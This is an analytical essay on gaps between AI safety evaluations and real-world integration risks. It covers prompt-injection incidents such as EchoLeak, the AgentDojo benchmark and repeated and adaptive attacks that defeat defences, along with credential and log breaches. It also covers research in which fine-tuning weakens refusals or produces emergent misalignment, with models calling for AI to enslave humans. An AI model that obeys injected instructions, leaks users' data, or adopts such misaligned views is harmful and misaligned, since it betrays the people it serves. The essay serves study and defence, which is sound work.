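*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is closer to the critics' concern because it covers finished products. It records public information on 30 agents in a standard set of fields, eight of which concern safety. Its researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all the agents (56%).

Only four of the 30 products had published safety evaluations specific to the agent. Many agents run on another company's model, and that model's system card describes tests with different tools, permissions and instructions. An agent's maker can cite the card, but it doesn't show what happens once the model can read a particular customer's files.

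The index also found that security certifications were more common than AI safety frameworks. To certify a company, an outside auditor typically checks how it controls access, handles stored data and manages changes to its software. So among these products, outside checks are better established for integration pathways than for the headline dangers. This is the reverse of the pattern in the system cards, and probably the best evidence against a general claim that the industry ignores mundane risks.

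It is less clear how reassuring this is. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews changes to its code without checking whether its assistant respects confidentiality labels in every mail folder, which Copilot failed to do. Business customers often ask for certifications before they buy, so companies may also get them to win sales. A blank field means only that the researchers found no public information.

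### Before release and after it

Reuel and colleagues also compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 183 evaluations published afterwards. The topics included bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. Developers' reporting was sparse, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

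However, outsiders can't make up for every omission. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, but only the developer can give an authoritative account of where its training data came from. The same is presumably true of log stores and internal data pipelines, which outsiders can't lawfully probe without permission. If developers leave these out of their reports, there will be little public information about them, no matter how many independent researchers take an interest.

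*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) reports a related imbalance in research papers. The study examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI by five leading companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on pre-deployment work, mainly alignment and testing, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. The study also found research gaps in areas including healthcare, finance and copyright.

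These gaps concern how people use AI and how it affects them, so they are only indirect evidence about plugins and logs. The papers also run only to March 2025, which predates every model in the table above. But the balance between work before and after release matters especially for integration pathways, because on release day a new model has no customer conversations in its logs, customers have not yet fine-tuned it, and many of the connectors people will attach to it may not exist. A system card written for that day is therefore much better suited to reporting what the model can do than to reporting faults in systems that other people will later build around it.

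## Connected tools and third-party software

A connector gives an AI product access to resources such as a mailbox, a sales database or a company's code. An attacker can get the model to misuse that access, usually through prompt injection, or can steal the access and use it without the model. Developers now test for prompt injection and publish the results. But in four prominent incidents from 2025 and 2026, most of the known damage came from stolen or abused access.

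### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victims

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract confidential data through prompt injection. Security researchers call it a "zero-click" flaw because the user didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical in a June advisory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

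The flaw is not known to have caused any harm. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it runs the servers and is best placed to know. However, the flaw stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it.

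Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, although several outlets called it the first of its kind on a major AI assistant. He says the danger arises when a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. An office assistant that reads email has the first two by design, so its safety depends heavily on controlling the third.

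AgentDojo, a benchmark released in June 2024, could have covered part of this. It placed hidden instructions in a simulated mailbox and recorded whether an AI agent followed them. It would have shown whether the model behind an assistant follows such instructions, but not whether Copilot's own software would let the data out, because AgentDojo doesn't include Copilot's filters or display. Finding the whole flaw required attacking the finished product, which outside researchers did.

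### Salesloft Drift, where the chatbot did nothing wrong

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let those companies connect it to their sales records in Salesforce, a widely used business database. To make this connection, Drift held access tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without entering a password each time.

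An intruder stole those tokens and used them to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracked the campaign. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent* puts the number of victims in the hundreds. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That figure is probably an upper estimate of the victims Google knew about at the time, since exposure to the stolen tokens doesn't prove that the intruder took a company's data.

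The theft also went beyond Salesforce. On 9 August, according to the cloud security company Wiz, the intruder got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Google then revoked the tokens and switched off the connection, while Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Customers were advised to replace the credentials for every application they had connected to Drift, because none of those credentials could be trusted any longer.

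In September 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published an account of its losses. The intruder had copied the text of customer support cases, where customers sometimes paste passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Even without a later break-in, Cloudflare was harmed because it lost customers' confidential messages and had to treat any credentials in them as exposed.

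Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated the breach for Salesloft and found that the intruder had been inside Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. From there the intruder reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. No AI safety evaluation published at the time would have tested any of these steps. The intruder would have got the same data even if Drift's model had resisted every jailbreak and prompt injection.

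This arguably makes Drift an ordinary software breach that happened to involve an AI company's product, since a calendar application with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. But customers gave the chatbot those tokens because a sales assistant is more useful when it can read and update sales records. The same reasoning applies to most AI agents, so companies will probably grant more standing access as models become more useful.

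### Binance and its own AI tool

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused by far the largest loss of the four. On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion. Drawing on the company's incident report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers had spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

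Most of the failures Binance described were familiar. In June an engineer installed a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who else worked on the company's wallets. In September the attackers deceived a second engineer with a fake job interview and infected that engineer's computer too. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials against the service that authorises payments.

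Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, overstates the connection to AI coding by blaming employees who let AI write their code. The first engineer was looking for an AI coding tool when the tampered software got onto the computer, but the software was a fake copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing other programs. People were downloading fake installers long before anyone coded with AI.

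The internal AI tool is more relevant, but the published accounts leave its role unclear. The attackers may have planted instructions that the tool's model wrongly obeyed, or they may have used the tool from a trusted employee's computer to make requests the employee was allowed to make. The second seems somewhat more likely, since the attackers already controlled the computer and had little need to trick the model. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt the tool and retired the affected engineers' credentials and tokens, which is consistent with either explanation.

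Whether an AI evaluation could have helped depends on how the tool was misused. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing tests of prompt injection against its models as coding agents, which would be relevant if hidden instructions caused the tool to misbehave. If an impostor used the tool with an employee's access, even complete resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. A tester would instead have needed to examine how a tool on one engineer's computer could help someone reach the systems of two others.

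Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought the victim's own AI tool was the only new element of the attack, and that the attackers needed no AI for the rest. If he is right, the whole $6.3 billion should not be counted as harm from an AI integration pathway. The sum depends mainly on how much money the wallets held. By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, and Binance had promised to cover all customer losses.

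### LiteLLM, a shared package

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. In March 2026 attackers uploaded two tampered versions to the public registry for Python code. The added code collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed it. FutureSearch, an AI company, reported the attack after the package made an engineer's computer run out of memory. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, later said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

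A package like this is an attractive target because developers often give it their keys for several model providers. But the failure didn't involve any model, so a system card for any of those models would have been irrelevant. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that they used in their build process and that attackers had tampered with earlier. Conventional security testing therefore doesn't guarantee that these components are safe, since the testing tools are third-party software too.

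### How AgentDojo made prompt injection measurable

Of all the weaknesses in these incidents, prompt injection is the one for which AI researchers have built a standard test. Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues published the best-known early version in *AgentDojo* (2024). They gave an AI agent ordinary jobs in four simulated settings and combined every job with every attacker goal in the same setting. The 97 jobs produced 629 security cases:

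| Simulated setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a banking case, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill. The agent opens the bill and finds text from an attacker telling it to send money elsewhere. Afterwards, a program checks the simulated bank account to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent the attacker any money, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's answer sounds harmful.

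This gives three rates: how often the agent completes its tasks without an attack, how often it completes them during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. All three are necessary because an agent that refused to open any email would be secure but useless. The 629 cases are less varied than their number suggests, because they use only 27 attacker goals. Adding one more goal to the office setting would create 40 new cases.

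The most effective defence in the original experiments was a simple limit on which tools the agent could use. Before reading any outside content, the agent chose the tools it would need for the job, and the software withheld the others. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, this reduced the attacker's success rate from about half to under 8%. It couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's job were also enough for the attack, as when an agent that has to pay a bill could use the same tool to send money to a thief.

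A separate program that scanned incoming text for injections reduced attacks by about as much, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Anthropic's biology classifiers later raised false alarms on researchers' ordinary questions too.

### Governments and the public join in

Published attacks quickly become less effective because developers can train models to resist them. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models, used AgentDojo to test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The institute's staff and British colleagues then wrote attacks for this particular model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on the same tasks. Someone who had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

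The institute also repeated attacks, since a model's answers vary between runs. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Sending 25 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, so the 80% figure is arguably closer to what a company should plan for.

Zou, Lin and colleagues describe a much larger exercise in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In a public contest, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, and every agent broke its rules at least once. Contestants tried many variations on each attack, so the percentage is a poor measure of an agent's safety. Attacks hidden in content that an agent read succeeded considerably more often than attacks typed directly by a user, which suggests that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't fully protect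 agents from attacks through connectors.

Developers' own figures also show that attacks can succeed more often when repeated. VentureBeat compared three developers and praised Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for reporting repeated attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attacks succeeded even after 200 attempts.

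If every attempt in the first of those results had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would be enough to succeed about 86% of the time. The actual rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so the model must have been easy to fool in some scenarios and very hard to fool in others. The average doesn't show which scenarios were easy, and a company would want to know whether its own use of the model resembles them.

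Newer models may do considerably better, but low attack success rates deserve some suspicion, whoever reports them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly used attacks that the defences' designers already knew about.

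### Are credentials left to someone else?

The incidents and tests suggest that AI safety evaluators test whether a model obeys hidden instructions, while conventional security testers check credentials and permissions. The headings in the September system cards and the certifications in the AI Agent Index largely fit this division.

The division is less clear for permissions than for credentials. AgentDojo's best early defence was a permission control, so the benchmark was already measuring permissions in a small way. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took the idea much further with CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a fixed program before it sees any outside content. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and who may receive it, and checks those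 labels before every action.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, against 84% for an agent without the defence. The guarantee comes from the software around the model, so it holds even when a prompt injection succeeds against the model that reads the text. However, someone must write the rules about which data may go where, and a bad rule would let data out even if the system worked as designed. AgentDojo is an AI safety benchmark that measures the strength of an integration pathway, which contradicts a strict version of the critics' claim.

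In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. It therefore advised them to design systems that limit the damage from a successful injection. If that is right, a buyer needs to know both how often injections succeed against a model and how much the model can access when one does. System cards can't easily report the second, because each customer grants different access.

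AgentDojo does not test for stolen credentials. Its user is always genuine, so Drift's customers could not have learned of this risk from its scores. The developer of a chatbot's model could not have inspected Salesloft's GitHub account either. Salesloft was responsible for securing that account, and an intruder had access for months despite its conventional security measures. The breach is strong evidence that this pathway had too little protection, but much weaker evidence that AI safety teams neglected it, because they were not responsible for testing the component.

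Customers could have checked part of this themselves with little effort. Before connecting a chatbot, a company can list what the chatbot's token allows it to read and remove any access it doesn't need. Someone could also run a drill that assumes the token has already been stolen and measures how much data it exposes. Such a drill might not have prevented the Drift theft, but it could have reduced the amount of data the thief found.

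The history of prompt injection also bears on the prestige claim. A weakness in how software reads email is a very mundane risk, yet prompt injection went from a newly named problem in 2022 to a standard part of system cards within four years, without a record of harm comparable to Drift's. Publicity probably helped, since "zero-click" flaws attract press coverage. But prompt injection is also easy to turn into a score that applies to any model, whereas the safety of a token depends on one company's settings at one moment. Ease of measurement explains the different treatment of these two risks at least as well as prestige does.

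## Logs and analytics: DeepSeek and OpenAI

People type into AI services all day, so these services build up much more sensitive text than was in the support messages Cloudflare lost in the Drift theft.

A chatbot company usually keeps conversations so that users can return to them. It also keeps technical logs of requests and errors, which help engineers trace faults or spot a misbehaving agent. An outside supplier often collects usage analytics, which record who visited which page, with what browser and from roughly where. Many services also host shared links, which are public copies that users make of their conversations to show other people.

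The same text can end up in several of these places, so a company could secure its main conversation database and still leave the conversations readable in a technical log.

### What people tell a chatbot

In early 2026 a security researcher found an exposed database belonging to Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app. 404 Media reported in *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* that some users had asked the app to write suicide notes and explain how to make drugs. A chat log can reveal more than a search query because it can hold an hour of explanation, including names, rather than a few words. The damage is also hard to undo, because users can't replace a leaked medical history the way Cloudflare could replace its exposed tokens.

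Shared links can expose conversations without a break-in. *Privacy Nightmare* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that Google searches turned up hundreds of shared Claude conversations in July 2026, including lawyers' discussions of legal strategy. The pages reportedly lacked a tag that instructs search engines not to list them. The report comes from a Reddit post, so the number is uncertain. The users had created the public pages themselves, though many probably expected only people with the link to read them. An automated check for the missing tag would have taken very little work.

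### Other people's chat titles

In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and found that the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window on 20 March. The details included names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached someone else, since a stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. It had confirmed no earlier cases but could not rule them out.

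The fault was in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. Requests shared a pool of connections, and each connection returned answers in the order it received requests. If the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the connection and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but when the leftover answer was the type of data the next request expected, the software accepted it and one user saw another's information. At the start of the nine-hour window, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that caused many more cancellations.

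A tester using a single account would never have noticed this. A load test probably would have caught it if it had simulated many users, cancelled some of their requests halfway and checked that each answer belonged to the person who asked. OpenAI later added a similar ownership check to the product. It also searched its logs to work out whom to notify, which would have been harder if it had kept none.

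### An open database at DeepSeek

The DeepSeek case took much less ingenuity to find. In January 2025, while the Chinese company's models were attracting worldwide attention, Wiz examined DeepSeek's security from the outside. Within minutes, Wiz researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open. Fortune (2025) confirms that it required no password.

One table held more than a million log entries, including chat messages and secret keys in plain text. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have reached passwords and files on the server. The entries went back to 6 January and Wiz published its findings on the 29th, so the log covered about three weeks at most, though the database could have been open for a different length of time. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch.

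A routine scan of DeepSeek's own internet addresses would have caught this, and the company could have run one every day. It is not known whether the exposure hurt anyone. Wiz only listed what was there, and its account doesn't establish whether someone less scrupulous had already accessed the data.

Wiz agreed with the critics that attention goes to "futuristic threats", while "the real dangers often come from basic risks". Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a commercial reason to think so, and one open database isn't enough to show how the two kinds of danger compare. The case also complicates the prestige claim, because DeepSeek's fame led Wiz to examine its infrastructure. Publicity can therefore draw testers towards mundane weaknesses as well as away from them.

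### A supplier that OpenAI didn't control

Mixpanel, an analytics company, collected usage data for OpenAI on the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attacker may have taken: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers. The attacker took no conversations, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data to write convincing fake emails. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer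 site.

*OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel claims more than 11,000 corporate customers. Even a perfect penetration test of OpenAI's own systems would have missed the weakness. A review of suppliers might have found it, but simply asking whether an analytics company needed names and email addresses could have done more good. If OpenAI had sent only account numbers, the thief would have got much less. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

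### The case for leaving logs to the security team

None of these faults was in a model, which is a good reason not to expect them in a system card. One log store may serve a dozen models, and engineers change it on a schedule unrelated to model releases, so testing it with each release would make little sense. Software companies already have people who understand caches and databases, standards for securing them, and auditors to check the work. A biosecurity specialist would not have helped find OpenAI's cache bug. OpenAI also sent a fix to the library's maintainers, which helped everyone else who used the library.

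This reply explains the missing headings in system cards very well, but it assumes that the established owners do the work, and their record is mixed. Badly configured access rules in Firebase, a Google platform for building apps, exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the app's maker, Codeway, fixed the problem within hours of a warning on 20 January 2026, though the database may have been open for a long time before. The researcher then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103. Checking whether one user's account can read another user's records would have revealed the flaw.

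Chat & Ask AI passes its users' questions to models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so conversations can leak from the app company's own storage, which those developers never see. Other small companies made similar mistakes in 2026. Bondu, which makes an AI toy, left more than 50,000 children's chat logs open to anyone with a Gmail account, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes an open storage folder at 302.ai, a service that gives access to many models. The folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, though nobody confirmed any malicious access.

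These cases are good evidence that some AI companies neglect basic security. They are weaker evidence against AI safety evaluators, and they don't show much about the largest developers, which have far more security staff.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets inside

Division of labour works less well for testing promises specific to AI services. One such promise is zero data retention, which means that a provider doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Many customers send prompts through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards them to inference providers, the companies that run the models. These customers therefore depend on promises by companies they may never have heard of.

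Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and unique fake credentials, known as canaries. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the credentials, so any attempt to log in with them meant that someone had read the prompt containing them.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports breaches at three providers. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest theft, thieves took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. At the other two providers, some of the stolen prompts carried the zero-retention setting, which Moore says doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

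The secrets were fake, so their theft harmed nobody, but the thieves probably copied other people's prompts as well as Dragos's. At least one provider, Together, has since disclosed that it leaked prompts in June and July 2026, as 杨 reported in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (2026).

Dragos also found companies and individuals reading prompts without breaking in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request, some sellers switched on logging and collected what customers sent. The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection.

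OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a provider's entry point for a particular model. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary, so not every withdrawal means that a provider broke its promise. OpenRouter said the tests had found no breach of its own systems.

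The response from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, is a particular problem for the idea that security teams already handle this, because the company's own security monitoring broke the retention promise. The monitoring had copied web addresses out of some forwarded requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included ones that OpenRouter had listed as zero-retention, according to a Chinese-language summary of the case, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had identified and deleted the addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anyone outside had seen prompts or answers, apart from the addresses being opened.

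### What a certificate covers

Software companies commonly show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their controls, or an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how they manage information security. Either could cover the database that stores conversation logs. If it does, an auditor would normally ask who can open the database and how the company monitors access, and a competent audit should catch a missing password.

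But the company sets the scope. SOC 2 requires the security criteria, while those for confidentiality and privacy are optional. A report can also leave out suppliers' controls, so a clean result for a chatbot company may not cover its analytics firm or the inference providers behind a gateway. Companies usually show the full SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, and a member of the public can't tell from a website badge whether anyone examined the conversation logs. The certifications recorded in the AI Agent Index are therefore evidence of general security work, but only weak evidence about the security of logs.

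A documented control may also fail in practice. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, argues that privacy checklists record what a company has promised but rarely lead anyone to test whether the system still keeps the promise as it changes. To check a setting that restricts data use, Kota would send matching test data just before and just after switching it on, then trace both through the company's internal records rather than rely on seeing the setting change on screen. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a survey of audits, but it fits the MiniMax case, where customers had a zero-retention setting and the addresses were stored anyway.

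### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can find an open database, as Wiz did, or search for shared conversations that Google has indexed. Customers can plant canaries in their own prompts. Within days of an embarrassing disclosure, OpenRouter announced that it is adapting Dragos's method to test this pathway continuously. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that endpoints must pass validation to regain zero-retention status.

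Canaries work best at catching careless or greedy readers. In one case, Dragos sent a prompt containing a planted address, and 24 days later somebody shared the address in a workplace chat and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first few characters of the address, so whoever shared it must have had a stored copy of the prompt. If that person had read the prompt without using the address, Dragos would have learned nothing. A canary that is not triggered for a year is equally consistent with the provider deleting every prompt and with it keeping them all in a log nobody has opened yet.

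## Fine-tuning services

Customers of a fine-tuning service send an AI company examples to train a model on. An insurer, for instance, might upload several hundred letters from policyholders with its staff's replies, and get back a model that drafts replies in the same style. Customers who choose zero data retention, by contrast, want the company to keep nothing they send.

OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later said that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI says fine-tuning lets customers write shorter prompts and use a smaller, cheaper model for a particular job. Customers don't need much data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to the standard method, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

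### Why the system card describes a different model

A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is stored in the model's weights along with everything else it has learned. Fine-tuning changes those weights. Call the original weights θ. Each of the customer's *m* examples contains some instructions *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. As Qi, Zeng and colleagues set out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), training looks for the change Δθ that makes those answers as likely as possible:

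$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over the customer's own answers. No term rewards the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests, so it will keep refusing them only if fine-tuning happens not to change that behaviour.

The system card reports tests of the original model, but the customer uses a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning does not change any filters that the provider runs outside the model. A fault introduced by fine-tuning also stays in one customer's model, whereas poisoned pretraining data can affect everyone who uses the original.

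### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which were both current in 2023. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The researchers then trained the models on public collections of ordinary questions and answers, and repeated the test. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score:

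| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (everyday tasks) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (everyday tasks) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of worst-scoring answers rose from about 18 to about 105 out of 330. A customer could easily miss this, because the model would do its new job well and most users would never ask it for anything harmful. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the original model's safety training too much and add no precautions.

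They suggest two possible causes. The model may lose some of its earlier safety training as it learns the new material, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Faster, less stable training settings generally made the problem worse.

Adding refusal examples to the customer's data helped only partly. With 250 examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Both figures are about four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning, so a provider couldn't fix the problem just by adding more of the same safety data.

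Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others. This happened in both models and with every harmless dataset for which the researchers compared categories. Qi and colleagues suspect that developers' safety training may have covered some subjects better than others, though they say the original training text could also explain the pattern. If they are right about the safety training, concentrating on a few dangers leaves refusals on other subjects easier to weaken. Tests of the original model might not reveal this, since a model can refuse reliably until a customer trains it on other data.

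Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage than harmless data, and researchers have shown that a determined customer can get past providers' checks. But harmless data can also cause damage by accident. Checking the data is little use against this because it contains nothing to flag, so someone has to test the finished model.

### One narrow task, and answers to unrelated questions

Testing whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests may not be enough either, because it could miss the change described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The paper, published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account of a finding they first reported in 2025.

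Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security weakness. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected, but its answers on subjects unrelated to code also changed, which they did not expect. Asked harmless questions, it sometimes gave violent advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

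The researchers also ran three comparisons to find the cause of this broad change. It did not appear in models trained in a similar way on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the broad change either. The researchers infer that the intent the examples imply matters as well as their content.

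The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. They might therefore score fairly well on a test made up entirely of such requests, like the one Qi and colleagues used. The two studies found different faults, and a provider would need different questions to detect each.

It is harder to know how often this would happen to a real customer. The 20% and 50% figures come from questions the researchers selected, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Few companies would train a model entirely on insecure code, although their own code could well contain some. Other teams got similar effects, at rates of up to 40%, from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, but those datasets also consisted entirely of bad advice. Betley and colleagues mention an experiment in which incorrect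 material that people had written naturally caused broad misalignment, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherent answers, which a customer would be more likely to notice.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this works reliably, a provider might be able to choose its test questions in advance instead of guessing. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that models it had trained to show beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, were harder to push towards harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. At least one provider is therefore researching the problem, regardless of what it reports about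 its customers' models.

### What the providers screen

Both OpenAI and Microsoft describe automatic tests of the fine-tuned model. After each training job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and shows the customer which categories it failed.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models customers could fine-tune, describes two checks. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of content. Customers can't change the thresholds.

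These checks block real customers' models, sometimes wrongly. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a model had failed the checks even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. The training examples were requests to analyse data and the steps for doing so, which doesn't sound dangerous. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from happening again.

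Testing the finished model is the right response to the problem Qi and colleagues found, and it goes further than the critics' complaint suggests. Whether it would catch a case like theirs depends on the thresholds, which neither company gives. A model that gives the most harmful kind of answer to a third of harmful requests might pass or fail, depending on where the threshold is set.

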